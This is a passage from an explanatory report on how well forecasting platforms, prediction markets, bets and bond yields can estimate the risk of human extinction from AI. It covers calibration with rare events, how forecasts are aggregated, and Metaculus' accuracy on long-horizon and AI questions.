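Which forecast scores better can also depend on the scoring rule. If 1.5% of the events happened in the long run, a forecast of 0.38% would get a better Brier score than one of 3%, because it is closer in percentage points. The 3% forecast would get the better log score, because it is off by a factor of two rather than about four.

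### How many questions a calibration check needs

A calibration check doesn't need a rival forecaster, but it needs just as much data. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, and none of them happens. This is only weak evidence that her forecasts were too high, because if every event had a 1% chance, there would be a 37% probability (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them happened.

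Ruling out a chance above 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 non-events in a row, because a run that long would occur less than 5% of the time if the chance were 1%. For other small probabilities, the number needed is about 3 divided by the probability.

| Chance to rule out | Independent non-events needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 30 million | about 90 million |

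These numbers only establish an upper limit. Showing that 1% is about right is harder. If three out of 300 events happened, as a forecaster who said 1% would expect, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance would still run from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which includes 0.38% and almost reaches 3%.

### Why correlated questions make this worse

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, meaning that the answer to one doesn't affect the chances of the others. Suppose the 100 questions ask whether each of 100 banks will fail this year, and each bank has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that no bank fails is 37%. If the banks can fail only all together, in a financial crisis, it is 99%. If they form ten independent groups of ten, and the banks in each group can fail only together, it is 90%.

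In the extreme case, where all the questions must resolve the same way, 100 NOs provide no more information than one. The 113 questions that seemed to favour the 0.38% forecast by a factor of 20 would then favour it by a factor of only 1.027.

Questions about the dangers of AI probably have this problem. How capable AI becomes and how well people can control it both affect whether an AI system causes a large cyberattack, helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. If dozens of such questions all resolved NO over a decade, the main reason might be slow progress in AI, so they would not count as dozens of separate tests of the forecasters' judgement.

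Researchers can allow for correlation only if they know which questions belong together. In its tournaments, Metaculus gives less weight to questions it judges to be highly correlated with others. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, an American prediction market, covering only 12,403 events. Contracts on the same event are linked. If one actress wins an Oscar, for example, every other nominee's contract loses. The paper therefore uses wider margins of error to account for these links.

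### Why good calibration in the middle isn't enough

A platform could collect thousands of resolved questions and show that its forecasts between 10% and 90% are well calibrated. This would be little evidence of whether its forecasts below 1% are well calibrated.

One reason is that errors in forecasts near zero barely change an overall score. Suppose two forecasters answer 1,000 questions and give the same forecasts on 950 of them. On the other 50, one always forecasts 0.38% and the other 3%, and none of the events happens. Their average Brier scores differ by about 0.00004, and their Metaculus baseline scores by about 0.2 points. These differences are easy to miss, even though one forecaster thinks the 50 events are about eight times as likely as the other does.

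Forecasters also use different evidence for the two kinds of question. When they estimate a 40% chance, they can often use polls or the outcomes of similar cases, and they soon find out if their methods don't work. They may have no similar cases for an event with a 0.4% chance, and may never find out if their estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

Extending a pattern from mid-range prices to extreme ones would also be risky. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based prediction market. The analysis used only prices between 5 and 95 cents, because tiny price changes outside that range have too much influence on its method. On Kalshi, prices more than a month before the deadline tended to be too close to 50%. The correction is to convert a price p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and multiply by a slope estimated from past results.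 At this horizon, the average slope was 1.32, and the slope for politics was 1.73.

If we ignore the other term in Le's formula, which allows for a general tilt towards YES or NO, a slope of 1.32 turns a price of 5% into 2%. It would turn 1% into 0.23%, while the same study's slope for politics would turn 1% into 0.035%, less than a sixth as much. Le had no contracts at 1% to check either figure against.

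### How prediction markets perform at low prices

Prediction markets have far more data on unlikely events than expert panels do. Researchers have long known of a "favourite-longshot bias" in betting, in which people pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 20,000 horse races that found this bias, and warns that a market can be accurate overall but badly calibrated at extreme probabilities.

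Bürgi and colleagues found a large bias in Kalshi's prices. They used prices from roughly the last ten days before each market closed, up to April 2025, and about two-thirds of those prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Roughly speaking, the events these buyers bet on happened less than half as often as the prices implied. But Kalshi contracts trade only at whole cents from 1 to 99, so traders can't express a probability of 0.38%.

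Polymarket has an even larger record. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades made there between November 2022 and March 2026. About 100 million were purchases below 10 cents in markets that had resolved. Together, these purchases lost 19% of the money spent, and the prices were 0.23 percentage points too high on average. These figures imply that the shares cost about 1.2 cents on average and that about 1% of them paid out.

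This seems close, and it is the best evidence here about probabilities near 1%. But the 95% confidence interval for the payout rate is wide, from about 0.6% to 1.3%, because many of the purchases depended on the same events. Even 100 million purchases are not enough to tell whether the prices were double what they should have been or slightly too low.

The result also depends on how returns are averaged. Buyers of cheap contracts lost 6.3% if every market counts equally, but gained 4.1% if related markets are grouped into events and every event counts equally. Events with many markets tended to give worse returns, and they get more weight when every market counts equally. Returns also varied by topic, with buyers of cheap contracts losing 46% in politics and gaining 25% in weather in the pooled figures.

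Most of this evidence suggests that markets overprice unlikely events, which would mean that a 1% forecast of extinction overstates the risk. However, some of the bias may come from people who enjoy betting on long odds, and that part wouldn't affect Metaculus, where users don't place bets. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) also describes a general tendency to overestimate rare events, so Metaculus forecasts may still be too high.

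By contrast, Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) concluded that people who predict a "sure thing" are probably missing many ways it could go wrong. If events that forecasters consider 99% certain fail to happen more than 1% of the time, then some 1% risks are larger than forecasters estimate.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, in an article from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, describes a study of geopolitical forecasts in which precise numbers improved accuracy most when the probabilities were very small. So forecasters can make meaningful distinctions near zero. But his example of a difference that matters for policy is between 5% and 2%, and forecasters who can tell those apart may still not be able to tell 0.38% from 0.038%.

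Proper scoring also gives people who are unsure of their judgement a reason to avoid extreme forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports on a survey of the AI systems in Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament. The trait that most distinguished the winners was setting a maximum and minimum for their forecasts. This makes sense for a system that is sometimes badly wrong, because one confident error can wipe out the gains from many correct answers. But a forecaster with a minimum of 1% or 2% will report that minimum whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

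## How many forecasts become one number

A platform that collects hundreds of forecasts needs a rule for combining them. On most questions, any sensible rule gives about the same answer. But forecasts of extinction vary so much that the choice of rule can change the published figure by a factor of seven, and sometimes by much more.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose each forecaster is typically off by 10 percentage points, some too high and others too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of n forecasts has a typical error of 10/√n points. The average of a hundred forecasts would typically be off by about 1 point. Metaculus says its community predictions are accurate because users have different information and biases, which tend to balance out. It adds that this works only if the whole group isn't biased in the same way.

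That condition can matter more than the size of the crowd. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is:

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters are each off by about 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average of a hundred forecasts is off by about 5 points, which is no better than the average of four independent ones. Averaging a million forecasts would hardly improve on that. The errors of people who forecast AI risk are probably correlated, because these people have often read the same essays and have never been able to check their forecasts against an outcome.

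The arithmetic mean of a set of forecasts never has a worse Brier score than the average score of the individual forecasts, however biased they are, but it can still be badly wrong.

### How Metaculus computes the community prediction

Metaculus takes each user's latest forecast, orders these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. The community prediction is the weighted median, with half the total weight on either side. By default, it excludes forecasts made by bots.

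These weights heavily favour recent forecasts. If all 76 forecasts on lbiii's question about AI still stand, the newest ten or so carry half the weight. On jzima's question about extinction from any cause, the newest 55 or so of the 1,700 would carry half. Favouring recent forecasts makes sense for an election, where old forecasts were made without last week's news, but on an extinction question the figure may move simply because a few dozen new people have made forecasts.

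Metaculus also withdraws a forecast when its age reaches 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the user reaffirms it or changes the setting. That is three days for a question open for a month, but about eight years for jzima's question, which runs from 2017 to 2100.

Until November 2024, the site also produced a "Metaculus prediction". Metaculus said in 2023 that this gave more weight to users with better records and extremised the result (pushed it away from 50%) to compensate for systematic biases. The gain in accuracy was small. For questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found a slightly larger gap across all questions, 0.122 against 0.127, and noted that the difference could be significant in some categories, such as AI. Because the methods differ,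 a "Metaculus prediction" of AI risk in an older article isn't comparable with today's community prediction.

### How a market price differs

Prediction markets have no such formula. The weight of each trader's forecast depends on how much money they stake. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that Metaculus is not a prediction market.

In a simple model, each trader bets whatever share of her wealth would make it grow fastest in the long run. The price then settles at the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If five equally rich traders put the chance of an event at 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the price would be 7.3%. It would be 22% if the trader at 30% were ten times as rich as each of the others, and 2.7% if the trader at 0.1% were ten times as rich instead.

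The median of those five beliefs is only 1%. This may explain part of the gap between Metaculus' 2% and Manifold's 14% for AI destroying humanity. Even if the two sites had identical users, a median would be lower than a market price whenever most users thought the risk was tiny and a minority were very worried. Market prices for extinction are also distorted because nobody could collect the winnings from a YES bet.

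### Four methods compared

The geometric mean of odds is a common alternative to the median and the arithmetic mean. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. To combine n forecasts, multiply their odds, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability. For the five forecasts above:

(1/999 × 1/249 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 3/7)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0156, which is a probability of 1.5%

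Extremising the result means raising the combined odds to a power greater than 1. An exponent of 1.5 lowers the odds to about 0.0019, a probability of about 0.19%.

The table applies each method to these forecasts and to four other sets.

| Five forecasts | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Extremised, exponent 1.5 | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.19% | 7.3% |
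| 0.0001%, 0.4%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 1% | 0.39% | 0.02% | 7.3% |
| 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 5%, 90% | 1% | 2.8% | 0.48% | 19.3% |
| 0.8%, 0.9%, 1%, 1.1%, 1.3% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 52%, 55%, 58%, 60%, 65% | 58% | 58% | 62% | 58% |

When the forecasts cluster, as in the last two rows, the median and both means are nearly the same. Extremising barely changes the result if the cluster is near 50%, but divides it by ten if the cluster is near 1%.

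The median stays at 1% in the first four rows. This protects it from joke forecasts and typing errors, but it would also stay at 1% if the most worried forecaster had excellent reasons for moving from 30% to 90%. Metaculus' weights can make its median less stable when there are few forecasters. For the forecasts in the first row, the weighted median would be 5% if they arrived in ascending order and 0.4% in descending order.

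The arithmetic mean makes the most sense when exactly one forecaster is right and we have no idea which. If each of the five forecasters is equally likely to have the correct model of AI, the chance of extinction is 7.3%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this method, using the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. Forecasters of AI risk do sometimes start from incompatible assumptions, with some expecting progress to stall soon and others expecting AI to soon surpass people at everything. But one person's forecast accounts for more than four-fifths of the 7.3%.

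Arithmetic means also add up correctly. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that the next global catastrophe will happen this century and be caused by AI, and a 1% chance that it will happen this century and have another cause. A second person gives 1% and 10%. Both put the total at 11%, and the arithmetic means, 5.5% for each cause, add up to 11% too. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2% for each cause, for a total of roughly 6.5%.

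Medians have the same weakness. Metaculus warns that its community predictions for a group of outcomes needn't add up to 100%, even if only one of the outcomes can happen. Multiplying medians, as in the Ragnarök calculation, can also mislead. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that AI would be the cause if one happened at 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively. The medians multiply to 25%, although two of the three people's answers imply a 9% risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. So Metaculus' figures on related questions could be inconsistent even if the same users answered all of them.

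In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after combining their forecasts. Suppose all five forecasters learn something that they agree should triple the odds of extinction. With the geometric mean, the result is 4.5% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, it is 14.9% if they update first and 19.1% if they combine first, so a group can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The median also gives the same result in either order, at least with five forecasters and a yes-or-no question.

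The geometric mean is also sensitive to differences between small probabilities. This helps if forecasters can tell one in a million from one in a thousand and hurts if they can't, as many of the people in FRI's survey apparently couldn't. A single forecast of 0% would make the combined figure zero.

The argument for extremising is that forecasters often hold different evidence. Imagine that two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue that raises the chance to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who had both clues would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. Any average of the two forecasts stays at 80%, which is too close to 50%.

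But this reasoning supports moving the combined forecast away from the forecasters' starting point, which needn't be 50%. If two people start at 1% and separate clues raise each of them to 5%, someone with both clues should say about 22%. Extremising away from 50% with an exponent of 1.5 instead lowers their 5% forecasts to 1.2%. Forecasters don't agree on a starting point for extinction by AI, so it isn't clear whether a correction should raise or lower the combined figure.

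### What past questions can settle

For ordinary events, there is a practical way to choose a method. Take a large set of resolved questions, combine the forecasts by each method and see which one scores best. Sevilla relies partly on a comparison of this kind by Simon M, who used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The Brier scores were:

| Method | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
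|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

The geometric mean scored best, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores about twice as much as switching from the worst method to the best.

Results for extremising are mixed. Sevilla cites a 2014 paper by Satopää and colleagues, who found that it improved geopolitical forecasts, with the best exponents ranging from about 1.2 to 3.9. On the Metaculus questions, an exponent of 2.5 made the log score worse, but a later test on more recent questions found an improvement with an exponent of 1.5. Simon M objected that Metaculus users had been underconfident before 2020 and were much better calibrated afterwards, so a correction fitted to old questions could overshoot on new ones. Sevilla withdrew a different correction, which pulls forecasts towards zero,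 when it stopped working on newer data.

For the five forecasts from 0.1% to 30%, an exponent of 1.2 gives 0.67%, and an exponent of 3.9 gives about 1 in 11 million. We can't determine the right exponent for extinction from past questions about wars and elections. If humanity survives, the method that gave the lowest number will score best, whether or not it was the most accurate. A method's success on ordinary questions is also weak evidence that it suits extinction, because the methods give similar answers to most ordinary questions.

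In the comments on Sevilla's post, a reader asked how to combine extinction estimates that span many orders of magnitude and come from fitting different statistical distributions to the same data. Sevilla preferred the arithmetic mean, because the high estimates mean a large risk is still possible, and ruling that out is the priority. The reader still preferred the median. Neither had data that could settle the question, and Sevilla suggested reporting both figures to show how fragile the estimate was.

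### Who is in the crowd

A commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* pointed out that most Metaculus users work for free. They also choose their own questions. Extreme answers have little effect on a median, but who chooses to answer can change it a lot when opinion is split. Suppose half of a site's users put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.5% and the other half at 20%. The median is 20% if the worried users are twice as likely to answer, and 0.5% if the sceptics are. The arithmetic mean would change much less, from 13.5% to 7%.

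Most users can also see the community prediction before they enter their own. Metaculus hides it for a while when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence everyone else's, but on a question about 2100 it then stays visible for decades. A newcomer with no strong view can sensibly move towards the community prediction, which will probably improve her score. But if she copies it, she adds a forecaster to the count without adding any information. If many people do this, the forecasts become less spread out and the crowd looks more certain than it is.

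A single number can also hide how much the crowd disagrees. When 384 people had answered, Metaculus showed a range of 10% to 66.6% around its 30% forecast for AI as the cause of a catastrophe. On numerical questions, Metaculus marks the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the forecast. If this range works the same way, half of the forecast's weight lay outside it. Recruiting more forecasters would make the estimate of the crowd's median more precise, but it wouldn't make the forecasters agree.

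### What to ask for besides the headline

Readers often check first how many people answered a question. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* starts from the common worry that some of the site's medians come from only a few people. For a long-running question, it also matters how many of the forecasts are recent, since those get most of the weight, and whether users saw the current figure before answering.

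Sevilla recommends publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles along with the number of forecasts. These percentiles would distinguish the five forecasts between 0.1% and 30% from the five between 0.8% and 1.3%, even though both sets have the same median. The arithmetic mean is also useful, because when it is far above the median, a worried minority accounts for most of it. Readers can then ask who those people are and why they disagree. If the platform publishes every forecast, readers can also redo the calculation with a different method and see whether their decision would change.

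## What a forecaster can win on an extinction question

Every method of combining forecasts relies on people thinking carefully and reporting what they believe. Markets normally encourage this with money and platforms with scores, but neither reward works properly on extinction questions.

In an ordinary market, such as the one on Stripe and Shopify, traders profit by correcting wrong prices. Those who bet on bad hunches lose money to them and have less to stake next time, so people with good judgment gradually gain more influence over the price.

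### A contract that nobody can collect on

Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity goes extinct. A YES share pays nothing if people survive, and if they don't, nobody is left to receive the dollar. The share is therefore worthless to its holder, even if extinction is almost certain.

A NO share, by contrast, pays $1 in every outcome its holder survives. Suppose the market closes next month, so interest hardly matters, and YES costs 10 cents and NO costs 90. Anyone who would otherwise leave 90 cents in the bank does better by buying NO, whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 60%, because extinction would make the money in her bank account worthless to her too. A pessimist might prefer to spend the 90 cents now, but she still has no reason to buy YES. The price of YES therefore falls towards zero whatever traders believe.

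Someone might buy YES hoping to sell it at a higher price after alarming news. But then the price reflects guesses about what later buyers will pay, and the last buyer holds a worthless share. Some markets are designed to settle on their own later price instead of on the event. Counting a population below 5,000 as extinction barely helps YES buyers, since the few survivors would have little use for dollars. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked what anyone could give him in such a world that would be worth as much as $50 is today.

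### A payout in 2100

Delay causes a separate problem. At 4% interest, a dollar due in 2100 is worth about six cents in 2027:

1 / 1.04⁷³ ≈ 0.057

Dillard's Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% in June 2026. If it used real money, a sceptic who was certain of survival could buy NO for 86 cents and receive $1 in 2100, a return of 0.2% a year. The same 86 cents in a savings account at 4% would grow to about $15. She would earn more from NO than from the savings account only if NO cost less than six cents, so YES would have to cost more than 94 cents. While YES costs less than that, neither the sceptic nor the pessimist has a financial reason to correct the price.

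The problem shrinks as the deadline approaches. In a market that closes in three years, the sceptic would gain by betting against any YES price above about 11%.

scrooge mcduck, who creates markets on Manifold, makes both complaints: YES holders can't win without being dead, and NO holders can earn higher annual returns elsewhere. He considers the prices uninformative and has tried markets on smaller AI disasters instead.

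An exchange could solve the delay problem by paying interest on stakes, but this would make the price less informative. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed a play-money version in which a user could make a $100 bet on a question about 2050 by tying up about $10 today. With interest at the market rate, the sceptic's 86 cents would grow as fast as in a savings account, and she would also win her bet. Sceptics would therefore have a good reason to buy NO. Nobody would have a reason to buy YES, because a YES holder still couldn't collect, so the price would fall towards zero. The long wait may be one reason today's prices stay above zero.

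### Manifold's prices as polls

Some users reply that this matters little on Manifold because traders there can't cash out their mana, so most of them probably bet on extinction in good faith. They add that the prices roughly match surveys. A price of 14% is hard to explain if everyone is trading for profit, and it is fairly close to the median of 10% in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, which also counted extreme disempowerment. But whether the price matches depends on the survey, since it is seven times the Metaculus forecast and more than thirty times the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament.

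If this reply is right, the market also loses the incentives that distinguish it from a poll. When traders simply report their opinions, nobody earns anything by finding better evidence, and careless traders don't lose their influence. The market becomes a poll weighted by mana, which people may have won by betting on elections or basketball.

In early 2025, Manifold's prices for AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%. Traders may have believed that almost all the danger comes before 2060, but anyone who thought the 2150 price should be much higher also had nothing to gain by raising it.

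Kendiukhov also opened markets whose winners could collect, including one on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, will ever say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. That market can resolve YES while people are still alive, but it only forecasts what Yudkowsky will say.

### Metaculus

Metaculus has no bets, so forecasters don't have to tie up money until 2100 or find someone to bet against. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, someone speaking for Metaculus said the site encourages users to forecast what they truly believe when a question's incentives are biased, as with extinction.

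The scoring rule can't enforce that request, because the log score makes honesty the best strategy only for forecasters who care about their score whether or not humanity survives. Suppose a user believes the risk is 10% but cares only about the scores that people will be alive to see. If humanity survives, a forecast of 10% earns a baseline score of +84.8, while a forecast of 0.1%, the lowest Metaculus allows, earns +99.9.

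In practice, this temptation is weak, because few of the people answering jzima's question will live to see their scores in 2100. They gain almost nothing by lowering their forecasts or by spending a weekend on the question. A user who wants AI risk to look larger or smaller than she thinks it is can enter a misleading number without penalty. Many of the forecasts are probably honest, but their accuracy depends on how conscientious users are rather than on the scoring system.

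### Real-money exchanges

No real-money exchange appears to list a contract on human extinction. US law doesn't explicitly ban one. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A contract on AI killing everyone doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories. But even with the commission's approval, an exchange would have trouble finding people to buy YES.

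### Paying the pessimist in advance

Two people can still bet on extinction if the sceptic pays the pessimist now and the pessimist agrees to repay a larger sum later if humanity survives. If the pessimist is right, she has had the use of the money and never has to repay it.

Suppose the sceptic pays $100 now, the bet runs for ten years and the interest rate is 4%. If p is the chance of extinction within that time, the fair repayment is:

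100 × 1.04¹⁰ / (1 − p)

The table also shows what interest rate would produce the same repayment on an ordinary loan.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Fair repayment for $100 now | Equivalent interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $148 | 4.0% |
| 1% | $150 | 4.1% |
| 2% | $151 | 4.2% |
| 10% | $164 | 5.1% |
| 50% | $296 | 11.5% |

If one person puts the risk at zero and the other at 10%, both expect to gain from any repayment between $148 and $164. The terms people accept are therefore some evidence of their beliefs, unlike the price of a YES share.

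Small risks, however, are hard to estimate from the repayment terms. Raising the chance of extinction from 1% to 2% adds only about $1.50 to the repayment. A 2% chance of default would raise the sum the sceptic asks for as much as a 2% chance of extinction would. Collateral would reduce the risk of default, but if the pessimist has to set the money aside as security, she can't spend it before the end. She would need to pledge something she could still use, such as a house.

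### Two bets with Bryan Caplan

The best-known bet of this kind is between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks fears of an AI apocalypse are fanciful. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human values has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" then. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, though he probably couldn't collect in that case.

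Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at a real rate of 2%, he would break even on the bet at about a 35% chance of doom by 2030.

That 35% is not a good estimate of what Yudkowsky believed. He explained in the comments that the bet didn't necessarily express a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky therefore wanted Caplan to bet on human survival.

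Other commenters had more ordinary objections. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Another thought the main uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember to settle in 2030. A third suspected that Yudkowsky's risk of default was connected to his views on AI. This is plausible, since someone who doesn't expect to be alive in 2030 has little reason to save for a debt due that year. A person might also risk $200 over 13 years for publicity or fun, so taking the bet doesn't show much about how strongly he believes anything.

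*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan until 2026. Caplan then paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Because that date is less than four years away, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at a real rate of at least 19% a year. At a normal borrowing rate of 2%, he would need to put the chance of doom at about 46% to break even. His bet is stronger evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's, but it involves only one person and a $500 repayment.

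Caplan thinks AI pessimists who took their view seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and he says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But banks limit how much people can borrow, and each increase in spending adds less pleasure than the one before. Someone who sees a 30% chance of doom also has to plan for the 70% chance of surviving with large debts.

### Interest rates as evidence

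Every ordinary loan is a small bet of this kind, because the borrower never has to repay it if humanity dies out. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that the bond market should therefore reflect what investors expect from AI. They later developed the argument in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

In their simplest example, someone sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. At an interest rate of zero, she can borrow $10 and expect to repay only $5 on average, so she wants to borrow. She stops wanting to only when the rate reaches 100%. If many investors thought like her, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. Economists summarise the relationship in the Ramsey rule:

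r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might die before it arrives, g is the growth rate, and σ is how much people want to even out their consumption over time. Extinction risk raises r by raising ρ. Rapid growth also raises r, because people who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save now. Chow and colleagues noted that the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon, or they were badly mispricing bonds.

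The argument bears more on when advanced AI will arrive than on whether it will cause extinction. The three economists combined a forecast of AI timelines with a 15% chance that the technology would cause extinction, and assumed growth of 30% a year if it did not. Their model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. But raising the chance that such an AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so the rate would be nearly the same whether investors expected extinction or rapid growth.

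Bond rates also can't be used to measure risks as small as those on forecasting platforms, or to distinguish Metaculus's 2% from Manifold's 14%. If AI has no effect on growth and all the extinction risk falls within the next 30 years, then by the Ramsey rule a 2% risk would add about 0.07 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 14% risk about 0.5 points. In 2022 alone, the rate rose by two points, which Chow and colleagues thought was probably due to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central-bank policy. Interest rates might still be enough to rule out a widespread belief that there is an even chance of extinction within ten years, since that belief would add about seven points.

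Chow and colleagues found almost no research on whether extinction risk raises interest rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Even if a high chance of extinction raises interest rates, a high chance of a global catastrophe that leaves survivors could lower them, because people who expect hard times save more.

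Investors who think the market is wrong also can't always profit from correcting it. They can bet against bonds, but they profit only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings. If AI killed everyone overnight, they would gain nothing, like the holder of a YES share. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that someone who borrows money and spends it now can benefit even if the market never corrects.

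### New evidence from 2025 and 2026

In an interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75% by March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He still considered it within the normal range and far below what a belief in imminent 30% growth would produce. He thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation had probably caused the rise. AI companies were also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can push up rates even if no lender expects extraordinary growth or extinction.

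Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner. The theory predicts that yields should instead have risen if faster progress meant either rapid growth or a greater risk of extinction.

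Taken literally, a simple version of the standard model would explain the fall in two ways, or by a mixture of both. Each release may have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or it may have lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second explanation adds up to a fall of 2.9 points in the annual chance. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and discuss other possible causes, such as good news about AI enriching people who save a lot or making US government debt look safer.

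They also tested whether a change in extinction risk could explain everything. Extinction would make all bonds that mature on the same date worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect their prices relative to each other. But long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed too.

Models differ on whether expecting transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates. The economist Caleb Maresca built one in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his warning against reading bond yields as a signal of what markets expect from AI. In a different model, Maresca (2025) found that beliefs about transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. If the same expectation can move rates either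 way, low rates are not good evidence that investors think extinction is unlikely.

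## How accurate platforms have been on distant questions and on AI

Prizes and scores give people little reason to be accurate about 2100, so anyone who trusts a forecast of extinction is relying mostly on forecasters' record on other questions. That record is large for questions that resolve within a few months, but it is very small for questions that take five years or more, and small for questions about AI however long they take to resolve.

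### Metaculus' record by horizon

A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and the question's resolution. The table shows the average Brier score of the Metaculus community prediction at several horizons, as of 2023. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Time before resolution | All questions | Brier score | AI questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
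| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.198 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | none | – |

Across all questions, users still did much better than chance a year ahead. Five years ahead, they did worse than someone who always says 50%, but that average covers only eight questions, so one confident mistake can change it a lot. If users gave 10% to an event that then happened, that alone would add 0.10 to the average score.

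On AI, the community prediction was worse at every horizon, and a year ahead it was no better than always forecasting 50%. The old Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records, scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions. Some users may therefore have known a good deal about AI that the median didn't reflect, though 13 questions are too few to be sure.

Critics called Metaculus's AI forecasts close to chance, citing a Brier score of 0.237 that came from only one of the site's AI categories. Metaculus replied with its 2023 study of 64 AI questions, which covered three more categories and in which the score was 0.207.

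That figure is also better than the 0.254 in the table because Metaculus averaged the score over the whole time each question was open, including the last days, when the answer is often nearly clear. The 0.254 is based only on the forecasts that stood a year before resolution, so it is the more relevant figure for judging how accurate forecasts are a year ahead.

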